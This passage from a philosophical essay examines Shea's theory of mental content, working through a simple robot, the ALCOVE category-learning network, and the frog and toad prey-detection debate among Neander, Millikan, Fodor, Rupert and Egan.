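Suppose we say instead that r correlates with the light level at the robot, and t with the light level at the power source. This explains why the robot ends up somewhere with the right amount of light. To explain why it reaches the power source, we must add that the light varies with distance along the bench. Similarly, r's correlation with the sensor's activity helps explain recharging only when we add that this activity varies with position. Likewise, on the output side, a correlates with how fast the wheels turn, which matters only because turning wheels move the robot.

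| Register | Correlation with an unmediated role | Correlations with a mediated role |
|---|---|---|
| r | The robot's position | Light at the robot, activity of the sensor |
| t | Location of the power source | Light at the power source |
| δ | Distance to the power source | Difference between the two light levels |
| a | The robot's velocity | Speed at which the wheels turn |

In his reply to Gallistel and two other reviewers, Shea makes clear that "unmediated" describes the explanation of how the behaviour was stabilized, not the causal route by which a signal comes to correlate with something. So r's correlation with position doesn't count as mediated merely because r responds to position only by way of the sensor.

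His example is a rat that sets off from a place L in a maze and finds food, which reinforces what it did. As the rat sets off, one of the location cells in its hippocampus is firing. The firing raises the probability that the rat is at L, that there is a little black dot on the floor, and that certain visible features are at certain angles to each other. The rat may well recognize L by those features, but the correlation with location explains its success directly, because it got the food by setting off from L in the right direction. If someone had painted over the dot and moved the landmarks, the same path from L would still have led to the food.

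Egan (2020) argues in *Content is pragmatic* that this preference for direct explanations comes from theorists rather than from nature, though the question is disputed.

Shea's approach helps with the signal that fired for 45 dogs and 4 horses. Suppose the signal makes the animal run away, and running away became established because it saved the animal from dog bites. Running from the horses had no benefit. The signal correlated better with "dog, or horse in poor light" than with "dog", but to explain the animal's success with the wider condition, we must add that most of the things that fit it are dogs. The stronger correlation's role is therefore mediated, and only the correlation with "dog" explains the success directly. The 4 horses then count as false alarms, as we wanted.

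"Nearby dog" is harder to exclude. If distant dogs never bite, running away was worthwhile partly because the dog was nearby. The theory may then imply that the signal represents nearby dogs, and that the animal made no mistake about the 5 distant ones. This seems acceptable because it follows from what the animal needed to avoid, not from a wish to explain away the errors.

### Why different parts usually get different contents

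UE information has to explain success through an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to an output. We therefore have to assign contents to all the components together, so that the contents jointly make sense of the processing.

The robot subtracts r from t to get δ, which here is 70 − 30 = 40. The power source's location minus the robot's position is also 40 cm. As Shea puts it, the internal steps "march in step" with the external conditions, which is why δ correlates with the distance still to go.

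Once the power source has a fixed location, r correlates perfectly with the robot's distance from it. For example, r is 30 exactly when there are 40 cm to go. But if r and δ both represented this distance, we couldn't explain why the robot calculates δ by subtracting r from t, because it would already have the distance.

The algorithm condition alone does not exclude every candidate it should. If the light fades evenly along the bench, the difference between two light levels is proportional to the distance between the two positions, so "light at the power source minus light at the robot" fits the subtraction just as well. Light is ruled out because its role in explaining success is mediated, so we need both the algorithm condition and the requirement that the role be unmediated.

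Shea also considers a simplified version of the primate visual system, in an animal that has learned to catch moving objects. One group of cells correlates with the colour of surfaces, another with movement in small parts of the scene, and a third with the direction in which a whole object is moving. The third group uses the other two. Neighbouring patches of the same colour probably belong to the same surface, so colour helps to show which small movements go together. Saying that all three groups represent the object's direction, the first two unreliably, would leave out how the animal computes that direction.

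Colour helps the animal catch things only because patches of the same colour tend to belong to the same object. Colour's role might therefore seem to be mediated by a further correlation, as light's role is in the robot. Shea's later reply partly answers this difficulty. The object's direction helps explain why the reaching was rewarded, whereas colour and local movement help explain how the third group of cells came to correlate with direction. Colour and local movement can be contents if they combine outside the animal in a way that matches how the cells combine inside it.

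Suppose a fifth register measured the light, and the robot converted that reading into a value for r. By the same reasoning, the fifth register could then represent the light while r represented the position. So whether a background correlation disqualifies a content depends partly on whether the system has a separate step that uses the correlation. The definition of a mediated role does not make this clear on its own.

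Different components usually have different contents, but Shea doesn't make this a rule. The visual system, for example, seems to represent an object's location several times over. One signal can also have two contents if two processes use it. The worm *C. elegans* makes a balancing movement when something presses on its front end. This reflex would get in the way when the worm pushes itself forward, so the motor signal for moving forward also switches the reflex off. For the muscles, the signal has directive content, meaning it specifies something to bring about, in this case forward movement. For the balancing mechanism, the signal can have the descriptive content that the worm is moving forward under its own power. The robot's register a also has directive content, since it correlates with velocity by causing it. Shea argues that not every component can be directive, because a system that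 copes with different starting conditions needs some signals that reflect how things are.

### Testing by strengthening a correlation

It may be hard to tell by reflection alone which correlation explains success directly, so Shea adds a practical test. The test is to list the natural conditions that a component correlates with, then ask how the system's chance of success would change if each correlation were stronger or weaker while everything else stayed the same. The correlation that makes the most difference in both directions is a good candidate for UE information.

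An invented calculation shows how this works for the robot. Suppose that r matches the level of light on 90% of runs, and that the light matches the robot's position on 80% of runs. Suppose also that the two kinds of error are independent and never cancel out, and that the robot reaches the power source exactly when r matches its position. The chance of success is then

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

If we make r match the light perfectly, success rises only to 1 × 0.8, or 80%, because the light is misleading on the remaining runs. If we make r match the position perfectly, success rises to 100%.

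| Change to the robot | r matches the light | r matches the position | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% | 72% |
| Perfect match with light | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Perfect match with position | 80% | 100% | 100% |

In the bottom row, r always matches the position, so it matches the light only on the 80% of runs when the light also matches the position. Its correlation with the light has become worse, yet the robot now succeeds every time.

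Weakening the correlations leads to the same conclusion. If r's match with the light falls by ten percentage points, to 80%, success falls by eight points, to 64%, whereas the same drop in r's match with the position lowers success by ten points.

At the start, r correlated more strongly with the light (90%) than with the position (72%). r would therefore have represented the light under a test based on the strongest correlation. Shea's test is based on the correlation that success depends on, which can be a weaker one.

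The calculation stipulates that the robot succeeds when r matches its position. In a way this assumes the conclusion, but the stipulation is about what gets the robot to a power source, not about what r represents. For a real brain or network, researchers would have to find out the equivalent fact for the conditions in which the behaviour was stabilized. Today's conditions are a guide only if they are similar.

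### A network on which the test cannot decide

Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, presents the network that Shea borrows for his box-sorting example as a model of how people learn categories. Each input unit stands for one dimension, such as brightness or size. Between the input and the output is a layer of hidden units, one for each object in the training set. A hidden unit is most active when the network encounters its own object, and less active the more an object differs from it. In the simplest version, the activity of hidden unit j is

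exp(−c Σ αᵢ |xᵢ − eⱼᵢ|),

where xᵢ is the present object's value on dimension i, eⱼᵢ is the value for the unit's own object, αᵢ is the attention the network gives to that dimension, and c is a constant. Each output unit adds up the activity of the hidden units, using learned weights, to get a score for one category.

Shea asks what the hidden unit for a category A object represents once the network has learned to sort objects into the two boxes. When the unit is active, each of the following becomes more probable, starting with the strongest correlation:

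1. The input units are in a certain pattern.
2. The object has a certain set of visual features.
3. The object is this particular individual.
4. The object has the features typical of category A.
5. The object belongs to category A.
6. The network will put the object into box A.

The last two correlations are equally strong. Shea chooses the third, so the hidden unit works a bit like a name. He bases this choice on the algorithm condition. The input units represent features, and the output units represent the category (and, as a directive content, the box). If the hidden units represent individuals, the network first recognizes which object it has encountered and then looks up the category. If they represented the category, the object would already be categorized at the hidden layer and the last step would be redundant. Shea also rejects the set of visual features as less explanatory, but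 he says little about why. Each object and its set of features always occur together in training, so his choice of individuals over sets of features looks less secure.

The evidential test works well at the output, where a closer match with the category improves performance most, but it does not settle whether the hidden layer represents the individual or the category. Suppose that in 100 trials the hidden layer picks out the right individual 80 times, a different member of the right category 12 times, and a member of the wrong category 8 times. The network puts the object into the correct box 92 times, because mistaking one category A object for another does not change the box. It would succeed all 100 times if the hidden layer always matched the individual, or if it always matched the category.

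Shea treats this as a tie, though it could even be a slight win for the category. Correcting only the 12 harmless confusions would strengthen the match with individuals without improving the results, and adding more such confusions would weaken that match without making the results worse. Shea therefore lets the algorithm condition decide, whatever the test result.

Shea also writes as if training produced the hidden units for individual objects, but Kruschke's network has them from the start, one for each training object. Training changes only the attention strengths and the weights from the hidden units to the output. This error does not hurt Shea's argument, because his theory allows a correlation to exist before learning uses it. The effect of the attention strengths on the hidden units matters more. According to Kruschke, the strengths change so that objects in different categories become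 less similar to each other and objects in the same category become more similar.

Suppose four objects are at the corners of a square with sides 2 units long. The two bright ones belong to category A and the two dark ones to category B, so size is irrelevant. Let c be 1, and let both attention strengths start at 1. When the network encounters a category A object, that object's unit has an activity of 1, and the unit for the other category A object has an activity of exp(−2), about 0.14. Suppose training then raises the attention to brightness to 1.5 and lowers the attention to size to 0.1. The unit for the other category A object now has an activity of exp(−0.2), about 0.82, while the units for the category B objects have activities of 0.05 or below.

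Each hidden unit now responds almost equally to both members of its category. If attention to size fell to 0, the two category A units would respond identically, so their activity would not distinguish one individual from the other. For categories this simple, training makes the hidden units fit the content that Shea assigns them less well. His answer is more convincing where the network needs several dimensions to sort the objects, because it then has to distinguish the individuals.

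### Where the account gives out

Shea calls the test fallible, and it can fail even in cases that are less close than this one. For example, a system may have a backup mechanism that takes over when a signal becomes unreliable. Weakening the signal's correlation would then do little harm, even though the signal normally explains the system's success.

Strengthening the right correlation can even make success less likely. Suppose an animal compares two internal signals to choose the larger of two piles of food, one with 20 items and the other with 18. The signal for the larger pile reads 22 on four trials out of five and 12 on the fifth. The signal for the smaller pile reads 21 on three trials out of four and 9 on the fourth. Both signals are right on average, and if their errors are independent, the animal chooses the larger pile 85% of the time. If the signal for the larger pile lost all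 its noise and always read 20, it would match the number of items better. But it would then be the higher signal only when the other read 9, so the animal would choose correctly just 25% of the time. Shea mentions this kind of case, in which the noise is lopsided, as a reason not to treat the test as a definition.

The test must also be limited to natural properties. If the robot's wheels jam on one run in ten, it would succeed only 90% of the time even if r matched its position perfectly. It would succeed every time if r instead perfectly matched conditions such as "the robot is at 30 cm and its wheels will not jam". Without this limit, the test would imply that r represents these odd conditions rather than the robot's position, though nobody would say that r represents the state of the wheels.

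Shea excludes such conditions because arbitrary combinations of facts do not make good causal explanations. This is plausible, and scientists in every field rely on something like it. But he gives no general account of which properties are natural. He leaves that to the theory of explanation, so whatever is unclear there is also unclear in his theory of content.

Even with these restrictions, some questions about content have no single answer. Shea leaves open whether the register t represents the location of a power source or the location of something worth reaching. Both correlations explain the robot's success without help from a further one, and strengthening either would have the same effect. He suggests that t may be correct if either condition holds, or that it may have a single correctness condition that our language is too precise to express.

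Settling what one component represents limits what the others can represent. If t represents the location of a power source, δ has to represent the distance to a power source, or the subtraction makes no sense. Shea makes the same point about an experiment in which Mante and colleagues (2013) trained monkeys to judge either the colour or the movement of a display of dots. A signal in the monkey's brain might represent that most of the dots are red, or that the display has more red overall. Another signal, which indicates what will earn a reward on this trial, is indeterminate in the same way. But a monkey that registered the number of red dots when the reward depended on the overall amount of red would have no good reason for its choice, so the contents of the two signals must match.

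More complicated systems tend to have more definite contents, because explaining their behavior takes more specific descriptions. Suppose the robot also had a register for the location of a repair bench, and went there only when it had a fault. Describing both registers as locating "a place worth reaching" would be accurate, but it wouldn't explain why the robot goes to one place and not the other. "Power source" would therefore be a better description of what t locates.

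The original robot has no such second destination. If its power source began to deliver a current that ruined the battery, there would still be a power source at 70 cm, but nothing worth reaching. There would be no answer to whether t was then mistaken, because while the robot was learning, the places with a power source were always the same places that were worth reaching.

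## What do rival theories say the same signal represents?

Shea designed the robot to illustrate his own theory, so the example suits that theory. Philosophers who disagree about content have mostly argued about a real animal, the frog. A frog shoots out its tongue to catch flies, but it does the same when a small pellet moves past on the end of a wire. If the signal that releases the tongue represents a fly, then it is wrong when the pellet triggers it. If it represents a small, dark, moving thing, then it is correct, and the frog was unlucky that the thing wasn't food. Fodor used this problem to argue against teleosemantics in 1990, and Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to address it.

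### What the cells respond to

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve and from the tectum, the part of the frog's brain where those fibres end. They placed an aluminium hemisphere around the frog's eye and used magnets to move objects over its inner surface. Earlier researchers had mostly used spots of light, but they also tried things that a frog would eat or flee from.

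Nearly all the fibres were of four types. Three types respond to one feature each: sharp edges, moving edges or dimming. The researchers named the fourth type net convexity detectors. Each of these fibres responds when a small dark object, up to about 3 degrees across, moves into the patch of the visual field that the fibre covers. A fibre whose patch is 7 degrees wide does not respond when a dark square 8 degrees wide crosses the patch edge first, but it responds well when the square crosses corner first. Objects paler than the background have almost no effect.

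In one demonstration, the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers 7 inches from the eye and the fibre did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the fibre responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the response disappeared. The frog behaves similarly. It will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, and it will starve when surrounded by food that doesn't move.

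Philosophers usually simplify this by imagining that each such cell triggers a tongue dart towards one location. The toad is a more realistic case, because neuroscientists have followed its visual signals further into the brain. A toad hunts a thin strip of card that moves lengthwise, as a worm does, and mostly ignores the same strip moving broadside. Several types of cell in the retina and brain respond differently to the two, but the responses of one type in the tectum, T5-2, match the toad's preferences.

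T5-2 cells do not distinguish cardboard from worms. Their preference is also a matter of degree, since researchers who compared cells along the visual pathway found none that responded to only one configuration. Damage to the pretectal thalamus, a nearby region that normally inhibits the tectum, makes the toad snap at almost anything that moves, including things far too large to eat.

### Content as what the system detects

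The philosopher Karen Neander, whose main example was the toad, held that a sensory signal represents whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing that signal. She called this a response function. Because a response is an effect, only properties that help cause the signal can be its content. The toad's T5-2 cells fire because of an object's size, shape and direction of motion. Whether the object is nutritious doesn't affect the light that reaches the toad's eye. On her theory, the toad's signal therefore represents a worm-like moving thing, and the frog's represents a small, dark, moving thing.

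This theory still allows errors. When a toad with a damaged pretectal region snaps at something enormous, its T5-2 cells are responding to something it is not their function to respond to. But a healthy toad that snaps at a strip of card has made no mistake. Neander argued in 1995 that nothing in the healthy toad's detection mechanism has malfunctioned, so there is no reason to call its signal wrong.

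The best reason for her view is that it fits what neuroscientists are trying to explain. They want to know how a toad picks out its prey, and it does so by responding to a certain configuration and movement. If they said only that a cell represents prey, they would still have to explain how the toad recognizes prey. In *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist* (2015), Neander observes that the sciences of the mind use content to explain what animals and people can do, but take content for granted. A philosopher can therefore ask which contents those explanations need. In *How Frogs See the World*, Schulte uses this question to test theories, instead of appealing to intuitions about frogs, and argues on this basis against Millikan's theory that the signal represents food.

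Shea objects to Neander's theory with the case of a toad that moves to a place full of small, dark, moving things that are not flies. The toad will snap at them and go hungry, yet on Neander's theory its signals are all correct. Shea thinks this explains the toad's failure poorly. He also rejects the argument from malfunction, because a function that concerns the outside world can fail when outside conditions are unsuitable, even if every internal part is working.

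Neander can explain why the toad went hungry. It correctly detected small dark moving things, but in its new home such things are not food. Her explanation also implies that the toad's brain got nothing wrong, however long the toad went on snapping, which Shea finds hard to accept.

A pattern of light on the toad's retina also causes T5-2 cells to fire, and does so more directly than the worm, so Neander's theory must explain why the signal doesn't represent the pattern instead. Neander answers that the toad responds to the pattern as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Shea objects that she has to add this principle specially to get the right result. The principle also raises the question of why responding to the worm-like thing isn't itself just a means of responding to food. Neander can reply that being food does not help to cause the signal, but that reply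 depends heavily on her initial decision to consider only causes.

### Content as what the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer, which is whatever uses it, and argues that the signal's content depends on how the consumer responds. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates her distinction with monkeys that give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the leopard call run into trees, those that hear the eagle call look up, and those that hear the snake call look down. Each call is true in the circumstances in which the listeners' response would help them survive, regardless of what made the caller cry out.

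Producers and consumers have what Millikan calls proper functions. Roughly, an item has the proper function of doing something if it was copied from earlier items that did that thing, and it exists partly because they did. In the frog, the consumer is the machinery that aims the tongue and swallows the catch, and its proper function is to feed the frog. To explain how this machinery fed the frog's ancestors, we have to mention that there was food where the tongue landed, but not that the food was dark. The signal therefore means something like "frog food there, now", and it is false when the frog snaps at a pellet.

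An important advantage of Millikan's account is that a signal can represent something even if it is usually wrong. A predator alarm may be false nine times out of ten and still represent a predator. The account depends only on the occasions when the signal's consumer performed its function, and these may be rare. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilize eggs, even though most sperm never meet one.

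Neander's supporters could naturally object that a small dark moving thing near a pond is probably a fly, so a frog that swallows such things will probably be fed. The signal's being true of a small dark thing would then explain the frog's success just as well as its being true of food. Millikan replies that this explanation is statistical, whereas her theory requires a causal one, because the likelihood that a dark thing is food does not nourish the frog. She adds that the objection confuses malfunction with failures that have other causes, and Shea makes a similar criticism of Neander's argument.

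That answer seems right, but "frog food" is still not very precise. Does it include everything the frog can digest, even things it would be better off not eating? In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan accepts that there is often no exact answer about what selection favoured, but she thinks this vagueness is local and most contents are definite within fairly narrow limits. In *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* (2024), she complains that the very large literature on the frog repeats confusions about how a theory like hers works.

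### Does the consumer need information?

Millikan defines content in terms of the conditions under which the consumer succeeds, but does not require the signal to carry information about those conditions. Shea argued in *Consumers Need Information* (2007) that this leaves a gap in her account, developing an argument by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith.

We would like to say that the frog got fed because its signal was true. On a purely consumer-based theory, this explanation is hardly informative. The signal is true when the condition that explains successful feeding is present, so the explanation amounts to saying that the frog got fed because the condition that explains its getting fed was present. Shea therefore proposed an input condition, which requires a simple signal to also carry correlational information about what it represents. The signal's truth then connects the frog's success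 to a relation between the signal and the world that we can describe without mentioning success.

Imagine a frog whose cell fires at random, beside a pond with so many flies that one dart of its tongue in five catches something. Its ancestors lived on those catches. Judged by its consumer alone, which did its job when food was present, the cell's firing seems to mean "food" and to be false four times out of five. But the chance that food is present is one in five whether or not the cell fires. The firing therefore carries no information about food, so under Shea's input condition it does not represent food.

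Millikan replied in the same journal issue. She agreed that simple representational systems depend on information, but said that information explains how a producer manages to make true signals, while the truth of those signals is enough to explain why behaviour succeeds.

She also thought correlational information was the wrong kind, and preferred what she calls locally recurrent natural information. Shea (2008), reviewing one of her books, describes her view that the correlations animals rely on usually hold only in limited places and times, and can be far from perfect. A dark speck might be a good sign of an insect at one pond but not in the next valley. Shea's later definition of exploitable information, which is restricted to regions where a correlation holds for a single reason, comes quite close to this.

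The two philosophers therefore agree that frogs rely on local and imperfect correlations, but disagree about whether the correlation helps make the signal a representation. Millikan could say that the randomly firing cell is not a counterexample to her theory, because she requires producers and consumers to have evolved to cooperate. But it is hard to see how this cell could cooperate better except by firing more often when food is present. If cooperation requires this, her theory also has an input condition, although a less explicit one.

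### Content as what explains past success

Shea decides what the frog's signal represents by asking why natural selection favoured the tongue dart. On his account, catching a fly at a certain location is a task function of the dart. Fodor had argued that if all the small dark things in the frog's past were flies, selection could not distinguish "fly" from "small dark thing". Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that frogs survive because their prey is nutritious, not because it is small and dark.

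He also excludes "something that promotes fitness", because it restates what we want to explain. The content does not include normal gravity, the presence of air, or the fact that the fly is not poisonous either. The dart would have failed without these conditions, but a causal explanation does not list everything that could have gone wrong.

This leaves "fly", "flying nutritious object" and "object worth eating". The input condition helps rule out "object worth eating", which is too general because the frog gets other food in other ways that depend on other internal signals. "A place worth reaching" was too general for the same reason in the case of a robot with two destinations. The other two candidates seem equally good to Shea, so he says the cell represents something "flyish" at a particular location.

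Shea contrasts this with theories on which a signal represents whatever underlies the regularities it detects. One example is a frog that spawns in small pools, almost all of them inside pitcher plants, and finds the pools by the look and smell of the plants. The plants are responsible for the pattern it has learned or evolved to detect, so on these theories its signal represents the plants. But the frog would not have failed at anything if it spawned in a pool with no plant around it, so Shea concludes that the signal represents water.

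The hardest cases for this approach are those in which an animal is not sensitive to what it supposedly represents. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus, which are attracted to the red of the setting sun. The attraction leads them uphill at dusk, away from the snorfs that hunt them in the valley. Selection favoured it for this reason, though possibly no living kimu has ever met a snorf or could recognize one. Intuitively, a kimu's signal represents redness.

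Shea accepts that, on his theory, the kimus' signal represents the direction that is free of snorfs if kimus are as simple as the systems he discusses. He suspects that our contrary intuition comes from imagining that kimus consciously see red, and he gives that intuition little weight in any case. He also rejects the objection's principle that a simple animal can represent only what it can discriminate. We may want to know how an animal manages to recognize the things it represents, and this question makes sense only if recognizing and representing can occur separately.

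The reply is consistent, although some readers will still prefer Neander's theory because of the kimus. The indeterminacy between "fly" and "flying nutritious object" is less troubling. Shea accepts it, as he did for the robot, and Bergman (2021) also treats indeterminacy as a real feature of some representations, not a defect in the theory.

### Laws instead of history

Fodor's own theory, the test of dependence between causal links that he proposed for the dog and the horse, does not appeal to evolution. In the frog, flies set off the convexity detector only because they are small, dark and moving. If small, dark, moving things no longer set it off, flies would not either. But if all flies became pale, they would stop setting it off while other small, dark, moving things still did. The link with flies depends on the link with small, dark, moving things, and not the reverse, so the signal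 represents a small, dark, moving thing.

This gives the same content as Neander's theory without her appeal to functions. It can therefore give content to an accidental duplicate of a frog from the moment it appears, which no theory that requires a history of selection can do. It also doesn't require us to determine what selection favoured.

But we can apply Fodor's test again. Small dark things set off the cell only by casting a certain image on the retina. If that image stopped setting off the cell, so would the things that cast it, but the image would still set off the cell if something else produced it. An object 7 inches away that covers 1 degree of the visual field is about 3 millimetres across, and one 2 metres away that covers the same angle is about 3.5 centimetres across. A cell that responds only to the angle cannot distinguish them. By Fodor's test, then, the signal seems to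 represent an image.

Fodor's answer for human concepts such as "cow" was that no fixed list of retinal images links cows to thoughts of cows, because people can recognize a cow from a moo, a hoofprint or somebody's remark. That is plausible for people, but the frog's cell depends on a narrow range of images, which Lettvin and colleagues described in a few pages. Fodor's theory works least well for the simple signals that the other theories were designed to explain.

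Another criticism of all theories that start from causes or correlations would make the dispute about the frog pointless. The philosopher William Ramsey argues that a detector is only a relay. Causal links exist everywhere, including in immune systems and thermostats, so finding one in a frog's eye gives us no reason to speak of representation. Rupert replies in *Representation and Mental Representation* that this reasoning would rule out most of science. Electrostatic forces also exist everywhere, but they still play a particular role in copying genes.

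On Rupert's view, a detector becomes a mental representation under three conditions. It must belong to a larger system whose interacting parts explain intelligent behaviour. It must help guide behaviour towards the things it tracks. And it must have its role because of a distinctively cognitive process, such as the correction of errors in learning. His example is a unit in a person's brain that becomes active when an acquaintance, John, appears and helps cause the person to greet John and lend him things. If the person says "Hi, John" to a stranger named Tom, the same unit explains the mistake.

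Rupert compares saying that the unit represents "John or Tom" to overfitting, in which a statistical model matches the data it was built from so closely that it predicts new data badly. "John or Tom" fits everything observed so far, but the next stranger who looks like John will probably not be Tom. This is a good answer to the disjunction problem, and unlike Shea's, it doesn't use past rewards.

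Rupert's defence doesn't help much with the frog, which he does not discuss. "Fly or pellet" overfits in the way he describes, because the frog will also snap at a bit of dangled meat. But "small dark moving thing" is not an arbitrary list, and it predicts what a frog will snap at next better than "fly" does. The defence seems to favour Neander if the test of a content is how well it predicts behaviour, but it could favour Shea if the test is whether behaviour deals successfully with the thing represented. Rupert's example does not distinguish between these tests, because the person who recognizes John also wants to greet John.

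### Detection, use and success

The theories differ in what they count as an error. The table adds two cases to that of the pellet: a fly with no food value, and a cell that fires when nothing is in front of the frog.

| Theory | What the frog's signal represents | Pellet on a wire | Fly with no food value | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neander | Small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct | Error |
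| Millikan | Frog food | Error | Error | Error |
| Shea | Fly or flying nutritious object | Error | No definite answer | Error |
| Fodor | Small, dark, moving thing (if not an image) | Correct | Correct | Error |

Further recordings from the frog would not decide between the rows, because Neander and Shea can agree about everything that makes the cell fire, everything the frog does as a result, and how its ancestors survived. Schulte's proposal to look at scientific explanations is sensible, but scientists explain more than one thing about frogs. To explain how a frog picks out a target, they need contents that match what it can detect, but to explain why darting at the target usually gets it a meal, they need contents that match what the meal depends on.

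Shea agrees that an animal with several stages of visual processing can represent an object's size, shape and movement on the way to representing what the object is. He denies this only of the simplified toad in the philosophical literature, in which a single cell connects the eye to the tongue. A real toad has many types of cell between the two that respond to different stimuli, so by Shea's own standard, its retinal cells might represent small dark moving things while its T5-2 cells represent prey.

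Neander would still object to the second half of this, because T5-2 cells respond to card as readily as to worms. She thinks a signal's content has to match what the signal detects. Millikan thinks it has to match what the signal's consumer needs, and Shea thinks it has to match whatever explains the consumer's past success, provided the signal also carries information about it. They disagree about a toad hunting a strip of card because they differ on whether a signal can be wrong when every part of the animal is working properly.

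## Is the choice among correlations a fact about the system or about the person explaining it?

Neander holds that the toad's signal represents a worm-like moving thing, and Shea that it represents something nutritious. Frances Egan thinks neither has discovered a fact about the toad. In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), a review of her latest book, Orlandi explains Egan's view that Shea's answer suits someone who wants to know how the toad's visual system evolved, while Neander's suits someone who wants to know how it works now.

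Shea wants content to depend only on a system, its surroundings and its history. In her comments on his book, Egan accepts that all the correlations he discusses are objective, but objects that there are too many of them. The animal that reached for peanuts relied on L's correlations with both the light on its retina and the peanut's position. Citing the peanut gives a simpler explanation of the animal's success, but only because we have already described its task as getting peanuts. Egan points out that Shea justified his choice by saying that the other explanation would be "opaque" without an extra fact. How opaque an explanation is depends on what its readers find easy to follow, so she concludes that Shea's theory relies on theorists' preferences.

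Egan's other objection would apply even if Shea had a good way to choose among correlations. Shea argues that describing a system as representing things reveals patterns that a step-by-step causal description would miss, since many different light inputs lead to many different arm movements that all end with a peanut. Egan agrees that a description of light and muscles would miss this pattern, but she thinks we can state it by saying that L correlates with a peanut on the left and produces leftward reaches. On her view, saying that L represents the peanut's position is a convenient label for those facts.

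### Content as a gloss

Egan has a positive account of what such labels are for. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, develops it from two scientific models. In David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage of processing blurs the image slightly and then measures how the rate of change in brightness is itself changing. The result passes through zero where brightness changes abruptly, which is often at the edge of an object. In Shadmehr and Wise's theory of reaching, the brain works out the positions of the hand and the target, and subtracts one from the other:

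target position − hand position = difference vector.

If the hand is at (10, 5) and the target is at (40, 25), the difference is (30, 20), which the brain converts into changes in joint angles. A sailor could plot a course with the same subtraction, and Shea's robot does the same subtraction in one dimension.

Egan calls the numbers and vectors in these models mathematical content. The mechanism computes the same function wherever it is, so Marr's filter would still compute it as part of an ear. She calls "edge" and "position of the hand" cognitive content, which theorists assign to show how the computation helps a creature see or reach. In her view, the scientific theory consists of the mathematical function, the algorithm and structures that compute it, and facts about the normal environment (for example, that abrupt changes in brightness tend to occur at object boundaries). Cognitive content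 belongs to an informal "gloss" on the theory. If a shadow in dim light sets off the edge detector, the mechanism has computed its usual function correctly. We call the result a mistake because it did not help the creature see what was there.

Egan imagines a visual mechanism whose states correlate with edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism correlate with shadows. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. Egan says that this category is no less scientific than "edge", but that readers on either planet would find it a nuisance. She concludes that the choice of content depends on the audience.

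This example is a weaker objection to Shea than to theories that rely on correlation alone. If creatures on Earth succeeded because they detected edges, explaining that success by "edgedows" requires the further fact that edgedows on Earth are mostly edges. "Edgedow" therefore fails for the same reason as "dog, or horse in poor light".

Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) extends the view to everyday talk about beliefs and to perception. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she claims that no special relation has to hold between a mental state and what it is about, that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and that people always have a practical reason for attributing content. She also told a reader of the precis that "explanatory relevance is, in part, a pragmatic notion", which Shea denies.

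### What got the rat its food

Shea replies with the example of a rat that sets off from a place L in a maze. The firing of its place cell correlates with the rat being at L, with a black dot on the floor and with the angles between certain visible features. Of these, only being at L helped cause the reward. The food was at another place, F, and the rat's route led there because it started from L.

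Shea grants that the explanation in terms of location is also the less opaque one, but he denies that this is why location is the content. Longer texts tend to be harder to explain, yet a text's length depends on its word count, not on how hard it is to explain. Similarly, the volume of household objects correlates with their mass, but their mass tips the scales, regardless of which property someone prefers to mention.

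This is a good answer about the dot, and it also shows why a better measure of correlation would not settle the choice. Gallistel found Shea's notion of correlation too weak, but he warned that stronger notions are hard to define. To measure how well a tone predicts food, for example, experimenters may need to count the times the tone did not sound, and it is unclear how many of those there are in an hour. Gallistel suggested mutual information instead. His *Where meanings arise and how* (2020) starts from the sets of possible messages that a brain can receive.

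Shea answers that his own weak notion avoids this difficulty, and that we cannot tell what any one signal represents from mutual information, which is an average. We could measure how much a single signal raises the probability of each condition, but that would not settle what it represents either. Suppose the rat is at L on 10% of all occasions and on 80% of the occasions when the cell fires. The firing makes it eight times as likely that the rat is at L. If the only dot in the maze is at L, the firing also makes it eight times as likely that the rat is beside a dot. Gallistel's problem of which occasions to count partly remains, since the 10% also depends on it, but Shea treats that as a separate question about where and when the correlation holds.

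### Earlier steps in the computation

Many internal signals don't correlate with anything that directly caused a reward. For example, in the animal that learned to catch moving objects, the cells for colour and for small movements only help later cells track an object's direction.

Shea therefore gives the earlier signals, R₁ to Rₙ, a different test. The later signal is R, and its condition is C. We look for conditions C₁ to Cₙ, one for each earlier signal, that together make C more likely. The way they do so must match the way R₁ to Rₙ together produce R, and this must be why R is a guide to C. Shea stresses that these are all matters of cause and probability.

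That seems right, but it raises again the problem of how to exclude the retinal image. The wavelengths of light reaching the retina and the small movements of the retinal image also correlate with the activity of the same cells, and together they make a certain object direction more likely. In simpler cases, Shea excluded the retinal image because it didn't cause the reward. He can't use that reason here, because the colour of a surface didn't cause the reward either. If the colour cells respond to a red surface in the same way under different lighting, their activity correlates better with surface colour than with wavelength, which would be an objective reason to prefer surface colour. If the cells simply follow the wavelength, Shea's test seems to allow either content, or to favour the retinal one.

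### When two conditions both cause the reward

The rat got its food both because it started from L and because the food was at F. If causing the reward were the only requirement, the place cell could represent either condition. But if the food moves between runs, the cell still fires when the rat is at L, so its firing doesn't correlate with the food being at F.

| Condition | Correlates with the cell's firing | Helped cause the reward |
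|---|---|---|
| The rat is at L | Yes | Yes |
| There is a black dot on the floor | Yes | No |
| Visible features are at certain angles | Yes | No |
| The food is at F | No | Yes |

Only the rat's location meets both requirements, and neither depends on what anyone finds interesting.

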